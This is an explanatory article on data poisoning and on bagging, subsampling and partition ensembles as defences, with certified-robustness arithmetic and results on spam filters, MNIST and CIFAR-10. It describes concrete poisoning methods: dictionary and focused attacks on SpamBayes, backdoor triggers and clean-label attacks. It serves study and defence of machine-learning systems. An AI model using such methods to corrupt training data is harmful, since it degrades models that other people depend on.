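# Bagging and voting ensembles as a defence against poisoned training data

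## Poisoning attacks, bagging and robustness guarantees

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "spam" and "legitimate", learns its rule from a training set of labelled examples, so anyone who can add or alter examples has some influence over the rule. One family of defences trains many classifiers on different samples or parts of the data and lets them vote, in the hope that a few bad examples will sway only a few votes. The oldest method in the family, bagging, was invented in the 1990s to improve accuracy rather than security.

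Security researchers call a task adversarial classification when a classifier has to judge material from people who profit from its mistakes. The usual examples are spam filtering and intrusion detection (spotting attacks on a computer network). These tasks are awkward because the same people also supply training data. A spam filter learns from incoming mail, much of which comes from spammers. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a dishonest company that floods people with spam containing a competitor's name. The filter learns to associate the name with spam and discards the competitor's genuine mail.

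*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out that an attacker usually cannot access the training database directly but can often supply new data for it. For example, honeypots (decoy machines that invite attack) and web repositories collect malware samples for training, and malware writers control what is available to collect. The paper's attack starts with a single mislabelled training point and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error on separate data. That one point significantly lowered the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. The attacker in this experiment knew the learning algorithm and all of the training data, which the paper acknowledges is generally unrealistic and treats as a worst case.

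### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning happens before or during training. Evasion happens later, when the attacker alters the input without changing the model, for instance by putting a printed sticker on a stop sign so that a car's vision system misreads it. Some papers call poisoning "causative" and evasion "exploratory".

Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the error rate on all inputs until the classifier is useless. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify one particular input and leave everything else intact. It is hard to notice because the model still does well on ordinary test data. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give the attacker's label whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In an example from Cina and colleagues, the attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small percentage of the training images and labels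 all of those "parrot". The trained model then labels any dog with a yellow sticker a parrot. A sticker on a stop sign can be part of a backdoor attack or of an evasion attack, which exploits a weakness the model happened to have rather than one the attacker planted during training.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker does to the data. Here a poisoned point means a training example that the attacker has inserted, altered or relabelled. Label flipping changes only labels. Clean-label attacks keep every label plausible. For example, the attacker might add faint noise to a picture of a parrot so that its internal representation in the model closely matches that of a particular picture of a dog. After training on the altered picture, the model classifies that dog as a parrot. Deleting examples leaves no poisoned points, but deletions still count towards the attacker's budget.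 The number of poisoned points is r, and the size of the training set is n.

Papers differ in how they count an attacker's changes to the training data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) counts altering an example as one change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts it as two, a removal followed by an insertion. Altering 100 images is therefore 100 changes in the first paper and 200 in the second, so readers need to convert the figures before comparing them.

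### Bagging and its relatives

Bagging is short for "bootstrap aggregating". In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) starts with a training set of n points and draws n points from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. The resulting sample, called a bootstrap replicate, is the same size as the original set but contains some points several times and others not at all. A learning algorithm then trains a model, called a base classifier, on this replicate. Repeating both steps produces m base classifiers in total (Breiman mostly used 50 for classification). Given a new input, each base classifier votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

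With decision trees as base classifiers, bagging cut the error rate on test data by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set. On one simulated set, the error fell from 29.1% for a single tree to 21.8% with ten replicates and 19.4% with 25, after which more replicates made almost no difference. Breiman attributed the gains to instability, meaning that small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree. Voting cancels much of that variation, but a stable learning algorithm has little variation to cancel.

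How often does a given training point end up in a replicate? A single draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, and the replicate contains it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

A bootstrap replicate draws n points with replacement from n training points, so it includes any given point with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. This probability is 65.1% for n = 10 and 63.4% for n = 100, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, as n grows. Each replicate thus leaves out roughly 37% of the training points.

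For security, the more important figure is the 63.2% chance that a replicate contains any given training point. Breiman also bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the label of the most similar training point, and their error rates did not change on any of six data sets. He explained that in a two-class problem the prediction can change only if the nearest neighbour is missing from at least half of the replicates, and with 100 replicates the chance of that is below 1%. If the nearest neighbour is a poisoned point with the wrong label, then by the same arithmetic most of the base classifiers have it in their training data and follow it, so the vote reproduces the error.

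A random forest is a bagged ensemble of decision trees in which each tree can choose from only a small random group of input features at each split. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) reported error rates that compared favourably with those of Adaboost, then a leading ensemble method.

The random subspace method, which Tin Kam Ho published in 1998, grows each tree on a random subset of the features. Every tree still trains on all the training points, including any poisoned ones.

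Researchers began using ensembles in adversarial classification partly to defend against evasion. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tried bagging and random subspaces on spam filters that add up a weight for each feature of a message. They tested whether the ensembles would spread the weight more evenly, so that a spammer would gain less by changing a few heavily weighted features. Evasion is a different problem from poisoning, so a defence that works against one may not work against the other.

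### Isolation and dilution

Jia and colleagues illustrate the defence with three base classifiers and one poisoned point, which appears only in the third classifier's training sample. The other two train only on clean data, and if both give the correct label, they outvote the third, however the poison has affected it. If the two clean classifiers disagree in a two-class problem, the poisoned one decides the result.

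This mechanism works by keeping the poison out of most of the models' training data. A модel's training cannot be affected by a point absent from its data, so the analysis requires only counting, not a theory of how poison affects learning. If r of the n training points are poisoned, a sample of s draws avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The table applies this to a training set of 60,000 points, the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It compares full-size bootstrap replicates with subsamples, which are random samples in which s is far smaller than n.

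| Poisoned points (r) | Chance that a full-size replicate is clean | Chance that a subsample of 100 points is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 98.3% |
| 100 | practically zero | 84.6% |

Breiman's bagging does not isolate poison, because a single poisoned point reaches most of the replicates and ten reach practically all of them. Jia and colleagues write that most subsamples contain no poison when the poisoned points are a minority of the training set, but this does not hold in general. With 60,000 training points and subsamples of 100, most subsamples stay clean only while fewer than about 415 points are poisoned. Small subsamples also give each base classifier much less to learn from. Levine and Feizi divide the training set into disjoint parts, which isolates poison without relying on chance, since an inserted point can enter only one part.

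The other mechanism is dilution, in which nearly every base classifier has trained on some poisoned data and the defence relies on averaging. The amount of poison varies between classifiers. For a single poisoned point, about 37% of full-size replicates contain no copy, 37% contain one, 18% contain two and 8% contain three or more. If only the heavily poisoned classifiers go wrong, the others outvote them. In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued similarly that poisoned points are a kind of outlier and that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially when the most outlying points are less likely to be drawn. They tested the idea on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector.

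I think dilution is the shakier of the two on the arithmetic alone. A replicate holds on average exactly one copy of each training point, as the original set does, so plain resampling removes no poison. If the model were simply the mean of the data, the average over many replicates would converge to the original mean, poison included. Dilution works only if the poison badly distorts what the algorithm learns from some replicates and hardly affects what it learns from others. This is Breiman's instability again, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given learner shows it under a given attack. Lowering the odds of drawing suspicious points helps only as far as the defender can tell which points are suspicious.

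### What a certificate promises

Isolation limits how many votes a poisoned point can change, so counting votes can provide a certificate, a proof that no change to the training data up to a stated size can alter a given prediction. Suppose three base classifiers are trained on disjoint parts of the data, and an attacker may insert one point. If they vote 3 to 0 that an email is legitimate, the attacker can change at most one vote. The result is still at least 2 to 1, so the prediction has a certificate for one insertion. If the original vote is 2 to 1, changing one vote may reverse the prediction, so there is no certificate. The certificate therefore depends on the vote margin, which is the number of votes for the winning class minus the number for the runner-up.

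This argument doesn't depend on whether the email really is legitimate, so a unanimous vote for the wrong label gets the same certificate as a unanimous vote for the right one. Papers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test examples that the ensemble classifies correctly and with a certificate against r poisoned points. Suppose an ensemble classifies 950 of 1,000 test emails correctly with no poisoning, which is a clean accuracy of 95%. If 720 of its predictions have certificates against ten poisoned points, and 700 of those are correct, then certified accuracy at 10 is 70%, and no attack with ten points can push accuracy on these emails below that. The other 20 certified predictions are wrong, and an attack with ten points can't change them either.

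The 70% is a lower bound, and real attacks may well do less damage. Certified accuracy assumes the attacker can poison the training set differently for each test example, as Levine and Feizi note, whereas a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) computes a collective certificate, in which all test examples share a single poisoning budget. The usual proofs also assume that one poisoned training point gives the attacker full control of a base classifier's output. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops that assumption for flipped labels and uses what is known about the base classifiers to prove stronger guarantees.

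A certificate also applies to only one input. If a photograph of a stop sign has a certificate, the same photograph with a yellow sticker on the sign still needs its own. That certificate would show that the sticker has no more effect on the ensemble's prediction than it would have had if the ensemble had been trained without the poison.

In principle, certificates can still be useful if the defender has never had clean data. A certificate of size r computed on the defender's data D covers every training set that differs from D by at most r changes. If the attacker made at most r changes, the unknown clean training set is one of those sets, so training the same ensemble on it would have given the same prediction. This argument requires the distance between two training sets to be the same in both directions, which is true for both ways of counting described above.

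The guarantee holds only if the poisoning is within r. The defender cannot tell this from the votes and needs other evidence, such as how many examples outsiders were able to submit. An attacker who inserts far more than r points may corrupt most of the base classifiers, and the ensemble's wrong prediction then also comes with a large certificate.

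## Bagging a spam filter and a web intrusion detector

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that relies purely on machine learning, and by 2008 it had more than 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker who supplied 1% of its training emails could make it useless. Three years later, Biggio and colleagues proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning attacks.

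### How the SpamBayes attack works

In this scenario, an organization runs one copy of SpamBayes for all its users and retrains it periodically, perhaps every week, on the mail they receive. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail. Users may then switch the filter off and see the attacker's advertisements, or a company may miss a contract bid from the attacker's rival. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose the headers, and the filter always learns the attack emails as spam. These labels are correct, because a careful user sorting the training mail by hand would also label the attack emails as spam.

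SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some smoothing for words with few appearances, the score is

a / (a + b),

where a is the share of spam training emails that contain the word and b is the share of legitimate ones. To judge a new email, the filter takes up to 150 of its words with the most extreme scores and combines them into a single score for the message. With the default settings, a message score up to 0.15 means legitimate and a score above 0.9 means spam. Anything in between gets the label "unsure", which is nearly as bad for a legitimate email, because users then have to go looking for it.

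An email full of ordinary words raises a for all of them at once. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and then trains on 101 attack emails that contain every word in the table below. The formula gives these scores:

| Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
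| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

All three words start out as good evidence that an email is legitimate. The common word's value as evidence barely changes, but the rare word becomes strong evidence of spam. Names and technical terms are often rare in this sense, as are many of the words that mark an email as genuine correspondence.

Adding words to an attack email never hurts the attacker, because the scores of different words don't interact and the message score never falls when a word's score rises. The ideal attack email would therefore contain every possible word. Nelson's group approximated it with a dictionary of 98,568 English words, and then with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The two lists share about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list did considerably more damage because it also contains slang and common misspellings.

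The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron with spam mixed in. The filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. When the attacker added 101 emails with the Usenet words, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The 1% refers to the number of emails, and the attack emails were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 Usenet attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so each was over 300 times as long as the average original email.

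In a second attack, called a focused attack, the attacker guesses words from one particular email the victim will receive, such as the names of a competitor's products, and sends spam containing those words instead of a dictionary. In tests on 20 target emails and a 5,000-message inbox, 300 attack emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets with only 30% of the words guessed. With half the words guessed and 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

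In the same paper, Nelson's group tried two defences that were not ensembles. One of them, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each email before the filter learns from it. The group drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trained the filter with and without the candidate email, and averaged the difference in errors over five such draws. A dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, whereas ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every dictionary email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The defence failed against the focused attack, which targets an email that has not yet arrived.

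The other defence adjusts the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam to fit the training data. With it, legitimate mail was never classified as spam, but almost all spam was classified as unsure, even with only 1% of the inbox poisoned.

Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, compared the work to a 2004 technical report and said he hadn't seen spammers using those attacks.

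### Poisoned points as outliers

Biggio and colleagues start from the premises that poisoned points are outliers and that bagging reduces the influence of outliers. If both hold, a defender can bag an existing filter without knowing which attack to expect.

The abstract of Biggio and colleagues' chapter doesn't name the spam filter or the web intrusion detector used in the tests. The chapter's references include the SpamBayes attack and HMM-Web, a framework for detecting attacks on web applications that two of the chapter's authors had helped to develop, so the tests probably used SpamBayes and HMM-Web. The abstract calls the results preliminary and bagging "a very promising defence strategy", but gives no error rates. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and the premises need checking separately.

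Poisoned points are likely to be outliers, because an attacker who controls only a few points needs each of them to have a large effect, and a point that resembles the rest of the data usually has a small one. The dictionary emails, for example, are 300 times the normal length. Later work has also relied on this tendency, including *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), which looks for poisoned points among the anomalies in a training set.

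The focused emails fit less well. They carry the complete header of a real spam message and need only the words of one ordinary email. Nelson's group also note that attackers could adapt their emails to get past checks on size or word distribution. Label flipping fits worst of all, because it leaves the features of a training example untouched. A flipped email looks exactly as typical as it did before, unless the defender compares it with others that carry the same label. (Label flipping against random forests comes up in a later section.)

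### What bagging does to influential points

For the second premise, the chapter could draw on *Bagging Equalizes Influence* (Grandvalet, 2004), which found that bagging makes the training points contribute more equally to the result. The usual explanation of bagging is instead that averaging over many replicates reduces variance.

His simplest experiment estimates the centre of 20 numbers. Most come from a narrow bell curve, and the rest come from one ten times as wide, which produces outliers. The ordinary average already weights all 20 numbers equally, so bagging leaves it unchanged. The median gives a weight of one half to each of the two middle numbers and zero to the rest. In a bootstrap replicate, some numbers are missing and others appear more than once, so the middle position often falls on a neighbouring number. Averaging over 100 replicates therefore spreads the weight across the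 numbers around the middle.

Whether this helps depends on the data. When 5% of the numbers came from the wide curve, bagging cut the variance of the median from 0.077 to 0.068. When 70% did, bagging raised the variance from 1.121 to 1.544, because the weight spread from the few reliable numbers in the middle to the outliers beside them. In the 5% case, the ordinary average had a variance of 0.321, so choosing the median over the average reduced the error far more than bagging did. A defender may gain more by switching to a learning algorithm that resists outliers than by using an ensemble.

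Grandvalet found the same equalizing effect in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A single point far from the others can pull the line towards itself. Statisticians call this leverage, and it's harmless if the point lies where the true line would pass. In simulations with 60 points and 30 variables, bagging halved the spread of the leverage values. Bagging made predictions worse when the regression used all 30 variables, but much better when the algorithm first had to select a few. About 10% of the points had dominated the choice of a single variable, and after bagging no separate group of dominant points remained.

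A poisoner deliberately creates bad leverage, so bagging should help by equalizing the influence of training points, but a simplified calculation, rather than an experiment, shows how limited that help can be. Suppose one poisoned point is so extreme that it determines the fitted model whenever it is present, regardless of how many copies there are, and has no effect when absent. It appears in 63.2% of replicates, so an average over replicates keeps about 63% of its original effect. If there are five such points, any one of which is enough, fewer than 1% of replicates lack all five, and the average keeps more than 99% of the effect. Natural outliers are less likely to combine this way because they tend to pull the model in different directions, while an attacker can make all of the poisoned points pull in the same one.

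### Drawing isolated points less often

Plain bagging gives every training point the same chance of being picked in each draw. Weighted bagging changes these chances, and the chapter by Biggio's group cites *Ensembles of One Class Support Vector Machines* (Shieh and Kamm, 2009) as an example. A one-class classifier learns a boundary around examples of a single class. This suits problems such as intrusion detection, where a defender may have plenty of normal traffic but few examples of attacks. Outliers in the training data stretch the boundary, so the classifier accepts things it should reject.

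Shieh and Kamm say that plain bagging is not much use here, because outliers are as likely to be selected as any other point and end up in many of the replicates. They therefore first estimate how crowded the data are around each point, using a kernel density estimate. This places a small bell-shaped bump on every training point and adds up the bumps, so the total is high where many points lie close together and low around an isolated one. Such estimates can be unreliable when the data have many features, so Shieh and Kamm don't use the density directly as a weight, but calculate how much it drops at each point when they remove that point's own bump. An isolated point loses nearly all of its density and gets a low weight, while a point in a crowded region loses very little and gets a high one. They repeat the calculation five times, accumulate the results, and then draw ten replicates with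 the final weights.

On real data the gains were sometimes large. In a test on medical records of breast tumours, with no false acceptances allowed, the share of genuine class members recognized rose from 67.2% with a single classifier to 88.9% with the ensemble. When a quarter of the training points were randomly swapped with test points, the share rose from 56.1% to 83.6%. On images of handwritten digits without added noise, the gain was smaller, from 45.2% to 49.7%. With 10% false acceptances allowed, the ensemble did slightly worse than the single classifier on the tumour data, at 92.2% against 93.0%.

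They also tried deleting the lowest-weighted points from two simulated data sets and training one classifier on the rest. This worked nearly as well, but in one case it left a hole in the boundary where genuine data was sparse. Weighted resampling avoided the hole because rare genuine points still appear in some of the replicates. *Bagged One-Class Classifiers In The Presence Of Outliers* describes another density-weighted version, which estimates density from the densities of single features and pairs of features, and reports improvements in tests on 20 data sets with and without added noise.

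The outliers in Shieh and Kamm's experiments were random rather than chosen to defeat the weighting. The simulated data had 50 noise points scattered evenly over the plane among 400 genuine ones, and the noisy versions of the real data were made by random swaps.

### What happens with 500 poisoned emails

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 10,000 training emails, or 5%. Each draw for a full-size replicate picks a poisoned email with probability 0.05. A replicate therefore contains 500 poisoned emails on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. Roughly 95% of replicates contain between 456 and 544.

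So every base classifier trains on about 5% poison, just as a single classifier would. Because none of them is isolated from the poison, full-size replicates can't support a certificate, as the next section explains. For most samples to contain no poison, the defender would have to shrink each filter's sample to 13 emails or fewer.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes behaves the same way. With 101 attack emails among 10,101, about 95% of replicates contain between 81 and 121 of them. If the counts of clean emails stay fixed, the rare word from the table above, whose score rose from 0.09 to 0.91, scores between 0.89 and 0.92 in these replicates. All of the base filters have learned that the word indicates spam, so a vote among them gives the same result. SpamBayes counts emails, and counts are about as stable as the average in Grandvalet's experiment. This arithmetic can't replace an experiment,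 because the final message score combines many words in a more complicated way, but it gives little reason to expect plain resampling to help much against this attack.

Weighting can do better in principle. For half of the replicates to be clean in the 5% case, sampling would have to draw each poisoned email about 760 times less often than a clean one. A tenfold reduction, which leaves about 52 poisoned emails in a replicate of 10,000, may be enough to protect some classifiers. In the SpamBayes example, though, 52 dictionary emails would still push the rare word's score to 0.84.

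A density estimate may also point the wrong way. Dictionary emails are far from ordinary mail, but they are nearly identical to one another. If an attacker sends 500 copies of much the same email, each copy sits under the bumps of all the others, and the estimate reports a crowded region. The following calculation is reasoning about the method rather than a test of it. Let the chance of drawing an email be proportional to its density, and suppose the 500 poisoned emails are practically identical. The result depends on how many close neighbours a typical clean email has, counting itself:

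| Close neighbours of a clean email | Poisoned share of each replicate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 57% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |

Without weighting, the poison's share would be 5%. The weighting therefore increases that share whenever the poisoned cluster has more members than a clean email has close neighbours. Shieh and Kamm's formula gives nearly the same percentages as simple density. Genuine emails differ in thousands of words, so the upper rows of the table may well be the realistic ones, but that depends on how the defender measures distance and how wide the bumps are.

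A single poisoned email, by contrast, counts only itself as a close neighbour. If clean emails have 100, the weighting draws the poisoned one a hundred times less often than a clean one, and it appears in only about 1% of replicates. Density weighting is therefore strongest against an attacker with one or two unusual points, and it can backfire against one who sends the same email many times. Deleting duplicates before training would remove exact copies, but an attacker can evade this by varying the wording while keeping the emails close together.

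### Bagging against evasion

In their 2010 work on evasion, Biggio and colleagues had used bagging for a different purpose, to spread a spam filter's weights more evenly.

Suppose the filter blocks any email whose words have a total weight above 5, and a spam email contains ten suspicious words with a total weight of 9.6. If one word has a weight of 6 and the other nine have 0.4 each, the spammer can misspell that one word, bring the total down to 3.6 and get through. If all ten words have a weight of 0.96, the spammer has to disguise five of them. Evenly spread weights make evasion more work, although they may reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary mail, where the most informative words should have high weights.

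Random subspaces could even out the weights because some base classifiers are trained without the most telling word and must rely on other words, which lowers the average weight of that word. Bagging may have a similar but milder effect, because each replicate leaves out some of the emails that make the word look telling.

None of this applies to poisoning. The dictionary attack shifts the scores of tens of thousands of words at once, so it doesn't depend on a few heavily weighted ones. A filter with perfectly even weights would still learn the wrong values from the attack emails.

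## A robustness guarantee for bagging on small random subsamples

Jia and colleagues proved a robustness guarantee for bagging when each base classifier trains on a small enough random subsample. They otherwise kept Breiman's method, drawing the s points of each subsample with replacement and taking a majority vote. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, including a randomized one, such as training a neural network from random initial weights.

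### Label probabilities

When a model is trained on one random subsample, its label for a particular image of a handwritten digit depends on which points were drawn. The label probability of "7" is the chance that a model trained in this way labels the image "7". If 90% of the possible subsamples produce a model that labels it "7" and the other 10% produce one that labels it "1", the label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

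In the theorem, the ensemble predicts the label with the highest probability, which amounts to a vote among infinitely many base classifiers. The gap, here 0.8, is the top label's probability minus the runner-up's, which is the vote margin as a share of all votes.

### How far r altered points can move the vote

Suppose an attacker alters r training points, and compare the subsamples that could come from the clean training set with those that could come from the poisoned one. Some contain the original version of an altered point, so they can come only from the clean set. Others contain an altered version and can come only from the poisoned set. The rest contain neither. These shared subsamples are equally likely under both sets, and they lead to the same models. The chance that a draw is not a shared subsample is

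q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s.

The proof then applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about telling two probability distributions apart, to sampling from the clean set and sampling from the poisoned set. The top label has probability 0.9 under clean sampling, and the lemma shows how low its probability could be under poisoned sampling. It is lowest if the label's votes come, as far as possible, from subsamples that are more likely under clean sampling than under poisoned sampling. In the worst case, then, every clean-only subsample voted for the top label. The attack removes all of those votes, and the label's probability falls to 0.9 − q.

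The same reasoning in reverse limits the runner-up. At worst, all of its votes came from shared subsamples, so it keeps them, and every poisoned-only subsample now votes for it as well. Its probability rises to 0.1 + q. The prediction is therefore safe if the gap is larger than 2q, which is how Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate the result. Solving for r gives the largest number of altered points with a certificate:

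r* = ⌈n(1 − (1 − gap/2)^(1/s)) − 1⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This version omits two small rounding terms from the original. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a certificate without those terms and called it tighter, but with n = 60,000 and s = 100 each term is smaller than 10^−477.

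With those values and a gap of 0.8, the formula certifies the prediction against up to 305 altered points. At 305 points, q is 0.3993, so the top label still leads by 0.5007 to 0.4993 in the worst case, but one more altered point could put the runner-up ahead.

| Points per subsample (s) | Chance that a subsample contains one given point | Certified alterations, gap 0.8 | Certified alterations, gap 1 |
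|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05% | 1,013 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 0.17% | 305 | 414 |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 30 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 3 | 4 |
| 60,000 | 63.2% | 0 | 0 |

The number of poisoned points the certificate covers is almost inversely proportional to the subsample size s. Even with a unanimous vote, the guarantee holds only if a subsample contains fewer than about 0.69 poisoned points on average.

Deletions and insertions have their own formulas. With s = 100 and a gap of 0.8, the certificate covers 957 deletions or 353 insertions. A deletion only removes subsamples, so the attacker takes votes from the top label without giving any to the runner-up. An insertion leaves every clean subsample possible but makes each slightly less likely, and it adds new subsamples that may all vote for the runner-up. An alteration both removes clean subsamples and adds new ones that may vote for the runner-up.

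An attacker who mixes the three kinds of change gains nothing over one who only alters points, provided that replacing a point counts as one change. Jia and colleagues found that the certified accuracy curves for alterations and for unrestricted mixtures coincide. This is because, for every r small enough to certify, the worst poisoned training set has the same size as the clean one. The figure of 305 therefore holds for any mixture.

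### Why full-size replicates certify no alteration

Breiman's original bagging sets s = n, so a single altered point appears in 63.2% of the replicates. Even if the vote on the clean data is unanimous, that point could change the vote of every replicate that contains it, and the attacker's label would win by 63.2% to 36.8%. The certificate therefore cannot cover even one altered point, because it needs q to be below half the gap, which is never more than 0.5.

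For a training set of 60,000 points, s must be at most 41,588 for a unanimous vote to certify even one alteration. Deletions are a minor exception: full-size replicates with a gap of 0.8 can certify one deletion, because deleting a point creates no new subsamples for the attacker to influence.

This limits what one can prove by counting votes, but full-size bagging of the kind Biggio and colleagues proposed may still help in practice.

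### Estimating the probabilities from m models

Nobody can calculate the label probabilities exactly, since there are 60,000^100 ways to draw 100 points from 60,000. Jia's group instead train m base classifiers and count their votes. If 900 out of 1,000 classifiers predict "7", the true probability of that label is probably near 0.9, but a certificate requires an estimate that is almost certainly no higher than the true probability.

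The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the probability at which the chance of getting 900 or more votes out of 1,000 equals the error the defender is willing to accept. An upper bound for the runner-up works the same way. In the experiments, the accepted error is 0.001 for the whole test set of 10,000 images. Dividing this equally among the images, and then among the ten labels, leaves 10^−8 for each bound.

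Such a strict standard makes the certificate smaller. If the vote is 900 to 100, the bounds are about 0.838 and 0.162, so the gap shrinks from 0.80 to about 0.68, and the certificate for s = 100 drops from 305 points to about 246. The procedure abstains if the lower bound for the top label doesn't exceed the upper bound for the runner-up.

A finite m also caps the certificate, because even a unanimous vote can't establish a probability of 1. If all m models agree, the lower bound is 10^(−8/m). The next table gives the resulting cap for n = 60,000 and s = 100:

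| Base classifiers (m), all in agreement | Lower bound on the top label's probability | Certified alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | none (abstains) |
| 100 | 0.832 | 241 |
| 1,000 | 0.982 | 393 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 412 |
| unlimited | 1 | 414 |

At least 27 models must agree before the lower bound passes one half. Beyond 1,000 models, adding more barely raises the cap, although it still helps with images on which the vote is split. The accepted error matters less than m. Dividing the accepted error by ten lowers the cap for 1,000 models only from 393 to 390.

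Jia and colleagues prove that the chance of any wrong certificate in the test set is at most the accepted error, here one in a thousand. But the guarantee is about the infinite vote, and a defender only ever has a sample of it. In the worst case with 305 altered points, the correct label leads the infinite vote by 0.5007 to 0.4993, so an actual vote among 1,000 models would be close to a coin toss.

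The other qualification is that the attacker must not know the draws when choosing which points to poison. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 points, a training point appears in 1.7 subsamples on average, but some appear in six or more. An attacker who altered 305 random points would reach about 40% of the models. By a rough estimate, one who knew the draws and picked the 305 most frequently drawn points would reach about 86%, far more than the certificate allows for. A defender should therefore draw the subsamples after the data has arrived and keep the random seed secret. (Deterministic certificates, which the next section covers, avoid both problems.)

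### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as "airplane" and "bird". The base classifiers were a small convolutional network for MNIST and the 20-layer ResNet20 for CIFAR-10. By default, m was 1,000, and s was 30 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

On MNIST with s = 100 and m = 1,000, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned points. An image is certified at that level only if the vote shares of its top two labels differ by more than 0.307 after the statistical correction. If all the dissenting models agree on one rival label, the winning label needs about 740 of the 1,000 votes. The result is impressive for models that each saw only 100 images, but MNIST is an easy task and 100 images are 0.17% of its training set.

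The group also compared bagging with two earlier certified defences on a smaller task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 13,007 training images and s = 50. At 50 poisoned points, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while both earlier defences had zero. One of them used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. The other randomly flipped pixels and labels in many copies of the training data and took a vote among the models trained on them.

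The comparison is a little unfair to random flipping. Its certificate counts changed values rather than changed images, and each image here has 784 pixels and a label. To cover arbitrary changes to 50 images, it must cover 39,250 changed values, which it wasn't designed to do. Bagging was also faster, because each of its models trains on only 50 images, while the alternatives train every model on the full set.

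#### Choosing s

A larger subsample size s gives higher clean accuracy but makes certified accuracy fall faster as the number of alterations r increases. This tradeoff is harder on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, because a network needs more photographs than digits to learn anything useful. With the default s = 500, no CIFAR-10 image can be certified against more than 65 alterations, even if all m = 1,000 models agree. The equivalent limit for MNIST at s = 30 is 1,300.

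Very small subsamples can also miss whole classes. If the ten digits are equally common, about 37% of 30-point subsamples lack at least one digit, and a model trained on such a subsample is unlikely ever to predict the missing digit. Chen and colleagues found that small subsamples are often badly unbalanced and that the models tend to predict whichever class is most frequent in their own sample. This lowers accuracy and splits the vote, which shrinks the certificates. They balanced the classes during training to counter this, but balancing can't supply a missing class.

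The sampling method matters much less. Chen and colleagues tried drawing with replacement, drawing without replacement, and including each point independently with probability s/n. The three methods gave nearly the same certified accuracy on every data set. The largest difference they describe was on the digits 1 and 7 with s = 10, where certified accuracy reached zero at 857, 855 and 868 poisoned points respectively.

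#### Transfer learning

Large certificates require small subsamples. The cap on a certificate is 327 alterations at s = 100, five times the cap at s = 500. Models that learn well from little data are therefore useful. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used Inception-v3, a network already trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, to extract features from each image, so the base classifiers only had to learn how these features relate to the ten classes. With s = 100 and m = 1,000, this raised certified accuracy significantly.

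The gain depends on the pretrained network being free of poison, which the experiment assumed. A poisoned network would affect every base classifier, and subsampling could not prevent this. Chen and colleagues add that a suitable pretrained network often does not exist, and they prefer to rely on training examples the defender knows to be clean. Every base classifier can train on all of these, so only the untrusted examples need subsampling. In their experiments, certified accuracy improved at every r as the number of known clean examples grew, with the largest gains at small s.

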